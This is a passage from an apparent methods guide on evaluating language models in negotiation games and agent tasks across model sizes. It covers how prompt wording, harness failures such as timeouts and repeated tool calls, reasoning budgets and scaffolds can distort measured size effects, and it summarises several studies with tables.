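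Researchers often want a reliability of 0.80, but no number of prompts could reach it with the variances Noël measured for Qwen2.5. Noël's figure of about nine prompts assumes that the models differ as much as published scores suggest. A stricter calculation, which treats the two halves of each pair separately, requires 56 announcements of a test. For OLMo-2, the measured variances alone were enough to calculate a requirement of 10 prompts.

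Noël's study measures internal probes, and none of its models bargained, traded or earned anything. Its variance shares and numbers of prompts therefore do not carry over to surplus shares, but an evaluator can still use the formula by estimating the variances from the game itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the models' average surplus shares have a standard deviation of 6 points, and that each prompt shifts each model's share by an independent amount, also with a standard deviation of 6 points. With enough games to make other noise negligible, one prompt gives a reliability of 36/(36 + 36) = 0.5, and averaging over four prompts gives 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8. If the standard deviation of the shifts is 12 points, the evaluator needs 16 prompts to reach 0.8.

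### Evidence that model choice can matter more

In other studies, the choice of model had a larger effect than the prompt. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had models assign each of 300 airports a probability of being a traveller's destination. They compared the answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The divergence between Llama models of 8B, 70B and 405B ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Changes to the prompt, such as the traveller's age or education, produced divergences of 0.13 to 0.33.

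The exception was the 70B and 405B models, which had a divergence of 0.365, compared with 0.330 from changing the traveller's age and 0.310 from changing the type of departure airport. The uncertainty intervals overlapped, so it is unclear whether model or prompt mattered more for this pair. The divergence between the 8B model and each larger model was clearly greater than that from any prompt change.

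These prompt changes added information about the traveller, so one would expect them to matter more than a rewording, which makes the result stronger. However, the Llama figures are averages over 20 traveller profiles. When they are calculated from a single context, as the Qwen and Mistral figures are, they fall to between 0.17 and 0.33, about the size of the prompt effects. Divergence also can show that the 8B and 405B models choose differently, but not whether larger models choose better.

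*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini created much less surplus than GPT-4o in a bargaining game where players trade coloured chips. The paper treats the first two as smaller models, although the developers do not publish the sizes of any of the three. Roughly 90 percent of the smaller models' offers swapped one chip for one other. Refining the prompt did not close the gap, which makes poor wording a less likely explanation, but a different prompt might still have worked.

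In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers retold a public goods game as a community project. A 70B Llama model still contributed far more than OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, although they ran the retold version only once. Results like these suggest that evaluators should measure how much the prompt matters in the game they are using. They should not dismiss a large gap between models of very different sizes just because the study used one prompt.

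### How to vary the prompt

Prompt design should start with a fact sheet that lists everything the player should know. For Alice, the sheet includes her $8,000 option with John, the order of moves, the number of rounds, what she knows about Bob, the reply format and her goal. Every version of the prompt should contain all of these facts and no advice.

About ten versions is a sensible target for a main comparison, given Noël's more favourable estimates, though they come from probes. A pilot with four versions on the smallest and largest models gives a first idea of how much the gap between them varies across versions. If the gap hardly varies, five versions may be enough. With a fixed budget, 50 games on each of ten versions are usually more informative about the size trend than 500 games on one.

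Two or three people should write the prompt versions from the fact sheet, without seeing results from the ladder. If they all edit the same draft, the versions will probably share its quirks. A language model can write some of the versions, but it should come from outside the ladder, because models may find text in their own style easier.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a good way to check paraphrases. A model rewrote 285 prompts under instructions to keep every number, physical fact and option in its original order, and to add no new hazards or moral rules. Two judges reviewed each rewrite, and the researchers dropped it if either judge objected. They did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep. The researchers read 50 of the remaining 262 themselves and found no change of meaning. An evaluator with only ten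 versions can read them all.

Every model should play with every version of the prompt, using the same products, reservation prices, opponents, number of rounds and sampling settings. The reply format should also stay fixed, so that a change in wording does not change how many moves the harness accepts. A length limit or a different split into turns should be tested as a separate condition with every model. Prompts tuned for each model size should be tested in a separate comparison.

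Researchers should report the result for each version of the prompt as well as the average. Suppose the 32B model's lead over the 4B model, in points of surplus share, is 20, 16, 14, 12, 11, 9, 7, 5, −1 and −3 across ten versions. The average lead is 9 points and the standard deviation is about 7. If the versions are a fair sample of prompts that people might write, the 95 percent interval for the average lead runs from about 4 to 14 points. The larger model therefore does better on average, but a researcher who had used only one of the last two prompts would have reported that the smaller model did better.

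## Tool calls, reply formats and time limits

A model can choose a sensible price and still earn nothing because the harness rejects its reply or the reply arrives after the time limit. If small models lose more moves this way than large ones, earnings will rise with size even if all the models bargain equally well. A time limit can have the opposite effect, because larger models usually take longer to reply on the same hardware.

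### Where a move can be lost

In many harnesses, the model playing Alice has to make a tool call, a structured command that software can read and carry out, to ask $9,400 for her product. The harness first has to fit the negotiation history into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The model then has to reply in time, in the right format, with the right tool and a legal price. If the harness rejects the call and allows a retry, the model may send the same call again.

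| Point of failure | Example | What the harness may record |
|---|---|---|
| Full context window | The history of offers no longer fits | End of the run, no deal |
| Timeout | The model is still reasoning when time runs out | Forfeit or default action |
| Wrong format | The model writes "I'd take $9,400" and makes no tool call | Retry, then forfeit |
| Wrong tool | The price goes to Bob as a message, not as an offer | A turn with no offer |
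| Illegal value | Alice asks $9,600 after $9,400, where sellers may not raise their price | Forfeit, or the nearest legal price |
| Repeated failing call | The model sends the same rejected call until its retries run out | Forfeit, or a run that reaches the step limit |

Whatever the harness records then counts as Alice's choice. A forfeit gives her a surplus of zero, just as if she had found Bob's price too low and walked away. A model that cannot write valid JSON looks like a tough negotiator if the default action is to reject, and a stubborn one if the default is to repeat the last price.

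Small error rates add up over a negotiation. If one failure ends the game and Alice has six moves, a model that gets each move accepted 95 percent of the time will finish 74 percent of its games. At 99 percent per move, it will finish 94 percent.

### Free-text and structured offers

In free-text bargaining, both sides write ordinary messages, and someone has to work out afterwards what they offered and whether they agreed. A message saying that similar products sell for $9,400 could be an offer, a hint or a statement about the market. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, argue that this ambiguity rules out reliable automatic scoring, because every payoff depends on how human annotators or another model read the text. A judge model such as GPT-4o may also misread some models more than others, so if small models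 write muddled messages, the judge's errors could account for part of the measured size effect.

Bergemann and colleagues therefore separate messages from offers. Their models use one tool to propose a price, another to accept or reject, and a third to send messages. They can also look up past prices, wait or quit. A negotiation lasts up to ten rounds, with at most three tool calls per turn. Only a formal offer can lead to a deal, so the program can calculate each side's payoff directly from the log.

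The drawback is that the game now also tests tool use. Bergemann and colleagues handle this well when they train two Qwen3 models (8B and 14B). Their training reward has separate scores for the share of messages with a readable tool call, the share of those calls that ran successfully, consistency with earlier offers, and surplus. An evaluator can record the same scores without training a model, and use them to tell whether a low surplus began with a broken call or a bad price.

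Deal rates alone cannot show whether a model struggles with tool calls or with strategy. Before training, the 8B model, as buyer against GPT-4.1, closed 53.5 percent of the negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible. Fine-tuning on example negotiations raised the deal rate to about 70 percent and the model's share of the surplus from 22.4 to 40.8 percent, but the examples taught tool calls and strategy together. For the 14B model as seller, the same kind of training cut the deal rate from 97.3 to 49.3 percent because the model held out for better terms. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately do not compare the two sizes, to keep the effect of training separate from that of capacity.

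Outcomes can still be ambiguous when offers are structured. During the second stage of training, each round added about 1,100 tokens, so a ten-round negotiation could approach the 16,000-token limit. When a negotiation exceeded the limit, the software inserted an artificial decision to quit and gave a reward of zero. This kept training stable, but in an evaluation the same rule would make a full context window look like a decision to walk away.

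Structured offers are still the better choice for comparing model sizes, because the harness can count the offers it rejects, while a judge's mistakes in reading free text go unrecorded. Evaluators who need free text should have people check a sample of the judge's readings for every model size, including negotiations the judge marked as failed.

### Nine language models in a freight market

The most informative example of interface failures in an economic task comes from *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a freight market where shippers pay carriers to transport goods. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software. Most of their tournament compares nine engines that are not language models, but an extension adds nine language models with between 1B and 72B parameters, from the Llama,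 Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families.

Each shipper negotiates with every carrier at once, over 12 alternating turns. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, based on shippers preferring the lowest price they have agreed and carriers preferring the highest. A carrier's margin is the agreed price minus a reference price for the route, so it can be negative. A shipper's profit is the sale price minus the cost of the goods and the freight. An agent with no match scores zero for the day.

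Every language model played 40 days as a carrier and 40 as a shipper, alongside three engines in the same role. Of these engines, R follows simple rules, OPT2 calculates the offer with the highest expected value, and ML2 learned to imitate OPT2. The prompt gave the model its exact legal price range and the history of offers. Carriers could never raise their price, and shippers could never lower theirs. Each call had a 90-second limit, and after two failed retries the model forfeited that negotiation.

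Against OPT2 and ML2, the language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and the other four were inconclusive. The table gives their averages, with unmatched days counted as zero.

| Model | Carrier: days matched | Carrier: margin | Shipper: days matched | Shipper: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −$18 | 50% | $3 |
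| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −$113 | 100% | $549 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | $25 | 97% | $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80% | −$64 | 97% | $463 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | −$136 | 60% | $407 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | −$21 | 100% | $909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90% | −$65 | 95% | $380 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −$88 | 100% | $585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 2.5% | −$0.40 | 2.5% | $4 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, ahead of R at $1,163, OPT2 at $1,149 and ML2 at $1,118. None of these leads was statistically significant. With only 40 days of data, its average could plausibly be anywhere from about $1,070 to $1,450. As a carrier, it earned less than half as much as OPT2 or ML2.

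DeepSeek-R1 70B found a match on only one day in 40 in each role. Its calls took about 92 seconds on average, so nearly all reached the 90-second limit. The three largest models were all too big for the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so part of each ran from slower memory. Llama 70B still replied in about 30 seconds and Qwen 72B in 31 to 42. For the shipper role, the researchers asked the DeepSeek models to skip their reasoning, but this did not make them reliably faster. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues rightly attribute the low match rate to their hardware and settings, and it is almost no evidence of how well the model bargains.

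R lost an average of $61 a day as a carrier, so a model could beat it by failing to trade and scoring zero on most days. DeepSeek 70B and Llama 1B both beat R significantly in this way. Only Llama 70B and Qwen 72B beat it by closing better deals.

### What remains of the size trend

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues group the models into three size tiers. As carriers, the smallest models averaged a profit of −$49, the middle tier about −$113 and the largest $1. As shippers, the averages were about $282, $512 and $721. Neither set of averages isolates the effect of size. The $721 average, for example, combines two large profits with DeepSeek 70B's $4.

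The researchers attribute the dip among carriers to forfeits. The smallest models failed more often, and scoring zero was better than the loss they would typically have made. Forfeits can explain only part of the dip. Dividing each margin by the share of days matched gives about −$48, −$80 and −$72 per matched day for the three smallest models, and −$113, −$136 and −$90 for the middle three. The middle three still did worse on the days when they traded, although matched days may not be typical of all days.

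Forfeits also cannot explain Llama 1B's result as a shipper. On the half of its days that ended in a match, it earned about $5, so it was paying almost the highest price it could afford.

The middle and top tiers differ more clearly. From 8B to 70B, Llama improved by $138 as a carrier and $716 as a shipper. From 7B to 72B, Qwen improved by $115 and $502 respectively. In all four cases, the 95 percent intervals for the two sizes do not overlap. Qwen2.5 gives better evidence of the effect of size because its models belong to a single generation. The Llama models come from three releases, so their training changed along with their size.

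Better formatting probably does not explain all of the improvement. As a carrier, Llama 70B gave a valid reply on the first try 68 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Llama 8B, but still earned more. Qwen's rate rose with size in both roles, from 45 to 55 to 78 percent as a carrier and from 58 to 81 to 93 percent as a shipper, so formatting may have contributed to its improvement.

Two model families therefore still show a size effect between about 7B and 70B, under a single prompt. There is no consistent trend below 8B, and the DeepSeek family has no usable result at 70B.

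### Why small models repeat a failed call

On one day in the freight market, DeepSeek-R1 7B tried to accept an offer and attached the price, $3,022.19. The rules required the price field to be empty for an acceptance. The model made the same mistake on both retries and forfeited the negotiation.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested the common assumption that a model in this position does not understand the error message. It compared how likely six models, with between 135M and 1.7B parameters, were to write a particular faulty call before and after seeing that the call had failed. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they wrote that exact call in 19 percent of cases after seeing the failure and in none before.

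To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the increase remained, so the content of the error message made little difference. About 83 percent of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model tends to copy it.

This has practical consequences for harness design:

- Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help.
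- Deleting the failed attempt and starting again made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because the model faced the same context that had produced the mistake.
- Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect.
- A block on generating the same text again makes an exact repeat impossible.

Within a family, larger models repeated themselves less. In the SmolLM2 family, exact repeats fell from 43 percent at 135M to 41 percent at 360M and 27 percent at 1.7B. Differences between families were at least as large, since Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B never repeated a call exactly. On a straight line fitted to the six models, the effect would disappear at about 38B, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20B to 79B. Gumaan gives the 38B figure to warn against relying on it.

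Gumaan also gave every model the same faulty calls. If each model had faced its own mistakes, the larger ones would have faced rarer and harder errors, which would have confounded size with difficulty. The same problem arises in any comparison of error recovery across model sizes, so it is best to insert identical failures at identical points in the game.

### Five harnesses and four model sizes

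A harness that stops these repeats can greatly change a small model's score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five harnesses with four models on 18 office tasks, such as cleaning a data file or writing a report from records. The study is one of the few that vary both harness and model size, although its tasks are not economic games.

Three of the models, with 0.75B, 1.9B and 4.7B parameters, belong to the Qwen3.5 family. The fourth is a 3.7B Granite model from IBM. Every harness had the same time limit for a given task and model. A program gave the files from each run a score between 0 and 1, and a run that reached the time limit scored zero.

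| Harness | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B (Granite) | 4.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.762 | 0.968 |
| pi | 0.172 | 0.409 | 0.714 | 0.893 |
| goose | 0.186 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.718 |
| OpenCode | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.632 |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0.150 |

The best and worst harnesses differed in score by 0.564 to 0.819, depending on model size. Mingbird, the best harness, gained only 0.304 between the smallest and largest models. But Mingbird started high and had less room to improve, and pi gained 0.721 over the same range, so these figures don't show that harnesses matter two or three times as much as size. Mingbird's score at 0.75B was also unstable, at 0.503 and 0.431 in two further collections.

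The measured effect of size depends heavily on the harness. With the same models and tasks, an evaluator would report a gain more than twice as large using pi as using Mingbird. The size-by-design interaction is about 0.42.

Repetition explains much of the difference at 0.75B. In one task, the model running in pi tried to list a folder with a command that the Windows machine could not read. It issued 274 listing commands, all but one identical, until the context window was full. The same model also got stuck in Mingbird, but the harness disabled the repeated call and cleared part of the context, and the model finished with a score of 0.786.

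Mingbird's repeat-blocking rule applies when a model calls the same tool eight times in a row or sends an identical call four times. Wang and Huang switched off only this rule at 0.75B, and the average score fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, the model produced some of the required files with the rule on but none with it off. No task showed the reverse. Each version ran once per task, and repeat runs of the same setup can differ by almost as much as 0.411, so the difference in files produced is more convincing evidence than the drop in average score.

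By contrast, the checks that Mingbird was designed around, which stop a model from declaring a task finished too early, made no statistically clear difference at any model size.

Time limits also affected scores. In a separate test of the Granite model at 4.85 bits per weight, Mingbird led pi by 0.329 when runs that hit the time limit received a zero. When Wang and Huang instead scored the files that existed at the limit, the lead shrank to 0.023, so most of the apparent difference in quality was due to speed.

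Wang and Huang wrote the Mingbird harness as well as the tasks and the scoring program, so the tasks may suit Mingbird. Mingbird also tells the model that it is running on Windows, and the other harnesses do not. The size of Mingbird's lead may therefore differ on tasks written by someone else, but the finding that the effect of model size depends on the harness does not require Mingbird to be the best.

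### Three false trends

Wang and Huang show that, in their data, the effect of the harness can seem to rise, fall or peak as models grow, depending on the measure. The following figures use only the 15 tasks with valid results for every harness and model, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Measure | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B (Granite) | 4.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst, all five harnesses | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.782 |
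| Best minus worst, without mini-swe-agent | 0.533 | 0.286 | 0.791 | 0.318 |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.461 | 0.246 | −0.061 | 0.071 |

With all five harnesses included, the spread between the best and worst scores appears to grow with model size. This is because mini-swe-agent requires a command in a fixed format in every reply. The Qwen models usually failed to provide one, so the worst score stayed near zero while the best score rose. Without mini-swe-agent, the fitted line is almost flat. Even with it, the slope's uncertainty interval includes zero.

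**A score ceiling can make a lead shrink.** Mingbird's lead over its best rival shrinks as the models grow, a statistically clear trend, but Mingbird was approaching the maximum score while pi still had plenty of room to improve. At 4.7B, Mingbird and goose both had perfect scores on six of the 15 tasks. Mingbird led goose by 0.262 on all 15 tasks, but by 0.436 on the nine that at least one of them had not fully solved.

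**A model from another family can produce a peak in the spread.** When we exclude mini-swe-agent, the spread jumps to 0.791 at 3.7B and falls back at 4.7B. The 3.7B model is the only Granite model, and OpenCode scored zero with it. The peak disappears if we also exclude this model.

The same patterns can occur in a bargaining study. A harness that both small and large models fail to use creates a floor, and an opponent who accepts almost any price creates a ceiling. A single Llama model among several Qwen models can add a peak. To measure how the effect of a harness changes with model size, Wang and Huang recommend leaving out harnesses that fail at every size and choosing tasks that the largest model cannot fully solve. They also recommend either including at least two model families at every size or measuring the trend within a single family.

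### Does following a format count as capability?

There is a good argument that handling tool calls and reply formats is part of economic ability. An agent that cannot place an order cannot trade, however well it reasons about prices. Real marketplaces also take offers through forms and software interfaces, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. Some format rules are part of the game itself. In the freight market, a carrier has to remember its last price because it is not allowed to ask for more later. If larger models are better at handling these requirements, their advantage is real.

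Many formats are arbitrary, so a failure may only show that a model's training did not suit the harness. The 4.7B Qwen model broke mini-swe-agent's reply format so often that 16 of its 18 runs ended with a format error, while none of the smaller Granite model's runs did.

A small amount of training can also change the ranking. In *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models had to choose the right tools from a list of 20. The table gives the share of single-turn requests for which Qwen3 models chose all the right tools, before and after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples.

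| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 51% | 50% | 66% | 64% | 74% |
| After | 68% | 68% | 68% | 87% | 92% |

Fine-tuning removed the differences among the three smallest models, so a comparison of models from 0.6B to 4B would show a size effect before training but not after. Size still mattered, however, since the gap between the 0.6B and 14B models was 23 points before training and 24 after.

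The 8B model scored 93 percent after tuning on the full set of 390,000 examples. The untuned 32B Qwen3 model scored 73 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 70 percent and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 62 percent. The comparison favours the tuned model because it was trained on data in the same format as the test, while the commercial models ran with reasoning switched off or in fast versions. The tuned model was also reliable only at choosing tools, and its score was 32 percent when Liang and colleagues required the arguments to match exactly as well.

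Strict scoring can also hide progress. In multi-turn conversations, one wrong tool choice reduced the whole score to zero, and almost every model scored zero. With partial credit, the tuned 8B model scored 39 percent and the untuned one scored 26 percent.

Changing the interface without giving the model any strategic help is a practical way to tell interface failures from failures at the game. For example, the harness could ignore the price that DeepSeek 7B attached to its acceptance. If the model then trades normally, the interface caused the failure, and we should not count it against the model's bargaining ability. If a carrier still raises its price after a clear reminder of the rule, it is failing at the game. A company choosing a finished product should count both kinds of failure, because both will cost it money.

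### What to log at each model size

The most important figure is the valid-action rate, the share of turns on which the harness accepts the model's reply as a legal move. Evaluators should report it for each model size and role, before and after retries. They should mark every default action in the log so nobody counts it as the model's choice. For timeouts, they should record the response time, the limit and the hardware.

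Invented figures for a 4B and a 32B model show why the reasons matter as well as the totals.

| Outcome of 1,000 turns | 4B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid on the first try | 820 | 930 |
| Valid after a retry | 90 | 20 |
| Default action after a format or rule error | 85 | 5 |
| Default action after a timeout | 5 | 45 |

Although the final valid-action rates are close, at 91 and 95 percent, a simpler reply format would mainly help the 4B model, and a longer time limit would mainly help the 32B model. Either change could alter the measured size effect.

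The log should also contain each raw reply, the error message, the length of the context and the state of the game. The freight study did not save the other side's offers, so we cannot tell whether the three that DeepSeek 7B tried and failed to accept were good deals. A run can also end normally without having worked. In Wang and Huang's study, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally. In an economic game, evaluators should check that every recorded trade, payment or contribution matches a valid move by the model.

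## Reasoning budgets and scaffolds

Even when the harness accepts every move, it may bring out only part of what a model can do. Alice's model may get a better price if it can think longer before each offer, keep notes on what Bob has conceded, or plan its next message. If only the large model gets these aids, the comparison confounds size with elicitation. Even if both models get them, the aids may help one size more than the other.

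### Settings that change how much ability shows

With reasoning on, a model first writes intermediate steps that the other side never sees, and then writes its message. Some developers let users turn reasoning on or off in a single model. Others release separate reasoning and ordinary versions, so a comparison between the two also reflects differences in training.

A tight limit on tokens per turn can cut a model off before it names a price. Labels such as "high" do not guarantee equal limits. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison of AI agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 4,096 reasoning tokens at the high setting, but OpenAI does not disclose the token budgets behind its settings.

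A retry can mean giving the model a second chance after a format error, or letting it choose among several draft messages. It can also mean replaying the whole negotiation and keeping the best result, which no real seller could do.

**Memory.** The harness can give the model the full transcript, a summary or running notes. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a module that shortened the history while two models wrote whole programs. It cut the text the models processed by 54 and 77 percent but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, perhaps because it removed details they needed later.

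**Planning steps.** Before each message, the harness can have the model write down a goal and a strategy. This takes extra calls and makes the prompt longer.

### Three rules for a fair comparison

| Rule | What stays equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings | Prompt, token limit, retries, scaffold | What does size change under this one design? |
| Same cost | Money or computation per negotiation | Which model does best on a given budget? |
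| Best settings for each model | Tuning effort and scoring | How well can each model do after careful tuning? |

Models run with the same settings can process very different amounts of text. Hu and colleagues found that, in a simple harness with the same step limit for every model, Qwen3.5-Plus processed about six times as much prompt text per task as Qwen3-Max.

Under the same-cost rule, models can use their budgets differently. A 4B model, for example, could write about eight times as much reasoning as a 32B model for the same computation. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in Salesforce's business software, compares agents at $0.50 and $1.00 per task. The harness still matters under this rule because it can change how many tokens a task takes. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27B model completed the same software task with about 17,000 tokens in one harness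 and 2.4 million in another.

A ranking by dollar cost can also change while the models stay the same, because providers change their prices. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent after release. A study of size should therefore report tokens and computation as well as dollars.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed the leaderboard's data, recommend using only the scaffold that people will use when the goal is to predict performance in ordinary use. To measure the most a model can do, they recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result. The second approach costs more, and its result depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched.

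### Reasoning in three negotiation games

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, compared models with reasoning on and off in three two-player games, played in English, German and Italian. In the first, the players divide items that they value differently. In the second, they agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon, subject to a weight limit. In the third, they rearrange objects on two grids until the grids match, although each player sees only one grid.

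Both players were always copies of the same model. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of games that the models completed within the rules by the quality of the outcomes.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
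| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

Turning on reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini by about 30 points and made GPT-5 almost four times as expensive to run. GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-5-mini with or without reasoning, so the higher tier added almost nothing here. Reasoning narrowed GPT-5's lead over Qwen from 42 to 18 points but widened its lead over Nemotron from 50 to 77.

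Two of the changes also involve different weights. The Qwen results come from separate instruct and thinking versions. The Llama reasoning model is distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so its lower score may be due to the distillation. In a sample of its reasoning traces, 34 percent repeated the same thought or action at least three times.

Because the score combines rule-following with quality, some of the gains may have come from better formatting. Qwen scored zero on the English balloon game without reasoning and 88.7 with it. A zero across 36 games looks more like a failure to follow the protocol than poor bargaining. The games also reward outcomes that are good for both players, so a higher score does not show that reasoning would win Alice a larger share of the surplus from Bob.

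Kapoor and colleagues found much less benefit from reasoning in other kinds of work. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort led to equal or lower accuracy. (Their abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties.)

The two studies are compatible. In the balloon game, the prompt gives each player the weights and its own valuations, so a player that calculates for longer can find a better set of items. An agent on a website often lacks information that it can get only by opening another page, so thinking longer may not help. The Claude comparisons also tested only one fairly small reasoning budget, so they do not rule out gains from a larger one.

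### PieArena: planning before every message

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a bargaining scaffold on 13 models, using negotiation exercises from business-school courses. Before each message, the model makes two private calls. In the first, it records the offers so far, the other side's concessions, and its estimate of the other side's priorities and limits. In the second, it sets a goal for the round, chooses tactics and drafts an offer. It then writes its message using these notes.

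In one example, a recruiter offered a job candidate a $40,000 signing bonus and then reduced it to $25,000. The candidate recorded the earlier offer in the notes, planned to ask the recruiter to restore it, and asked in the next message.

The main test of the scaffold was SnyderMed, a job negotiation over several terms. The two sides value the terms differently, so both can gain by trading one for another. The same model played both sides, 20 times with the scaffold and 20 times without. The score was the joint gain from the deal as a fraction of the maximum possible.

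The published averages cover only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement. The last two columns below also include the remaining runs and count each as zero, which is the joint gain when both sides walk away.

| Model | Deals only: without scaffold | Deals only: with scaffold | Number of deals | All runs: without scaffold | All runs: with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
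| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 18 → 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Grok-4 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 18 → 18 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20 → 18 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

On completed deals, the scaffold mostly helped middle and lower performers. Six models improved significantly, by 0.08 to 0.11, while GPT-5 gained 0.01 and Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874 on the same exercise. The number of models that did significantly worse than the students fell from six to zero with the scaffold.

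The average gain from the scaffold disappears when failed negotiations are counted. Across all 13 models, the number of deals fell from 240 to 222 out of 260 with the scaffold. The scaffold narrowed GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.21 to 0.11 on completed deals but widened it from 0.16 to 0.41 over all runs. These figures are rough because each model had only 20 runs per condition, and some failures may have been errors in the final contract form. Claude Opus 4.5 improved clearly on both measures. However, the claim that the scaffold brings weaker models closer to the best depends on leaving out the failures.

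In three other exercises, where different models played each other, the scaffold also did not narrow the overall range of average surplus shares, which was 0.403 to 0.582 without it and 0.370 to 0.603 with it. ERNIE 4.5 rose from 0.403 to 0.468, but o4-mini fell from 0.414 to 0.370. Some models made more arithmetic errors with the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's computational accuracy fell from 80 to 57 percent, perhaps because the notes and plans lengthened an already long prompt.

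Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 buy a property from business students. It took about 60 percent of the surplus on average, and the scaffold did not significantly increase its share.

### Do scaffolds narrow the gap between models?

In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python. A chatbot that only wrote the code succeeded 84 percent of the time. An agent that could run the code, revise it and decide when to stop succeeded 97 percent of the time, and the differences between models were smaller. Letting the chatbot revise its script was enough to produce most of the gain. Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much.

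An average success rate of 97 percent leaves little room for differences between the models. If the average weights all six equally, the worst must have succeeded at least 82 percent of the time. The agents might have differed more on harder tasks.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used harder tasks and got a different result. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds. One alternates between thinking and using tools, another gives the same model three roles (planner, actor and rater), and the third has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold for each Claude model, from the smallest tier to the flagship.

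| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Harder questions | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

On the harder questions, Opus answered 56 percent correctly with the simple loop and 84 percent with the three roles. It was the Claude model most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The other two flagships had smaller gaps, 17 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

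A large gap can mean that a scaffold hurt performance. Haiku's gap on the easier questions came largely from the plan-first scaffold, with which it answered only 23 percent correctly. An evaluator who adds a planning step to help a small model could therefore make it look worse.

The result for Opus also depends on how the analysis treats requests that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. The table leaves those attempts out. If they count as wrong answers, the gaps on the harder questions are 0.20 for Haiku, 0.10 for Sonnet and 0.14 for Opus, so Haiku is the most sensitive. Leaving them out makes sense if the failures were random, but the fault affected requests to fetch web pages and may have been more common on certain questions. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, and reasoning was off throughout.

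Hu and colleagues found both patterns in one study. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a simple harness and in OpenCode, a more complex one. When the models repaired reported software bugs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. When the models wrote whole programs from scratch, only the strongest consistently benefited from OpenCode. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest or the strongest with repairs, but it did help those in between. These models belong to successive releases, so the pattern follows capability and cannot be attributed to parameter count.

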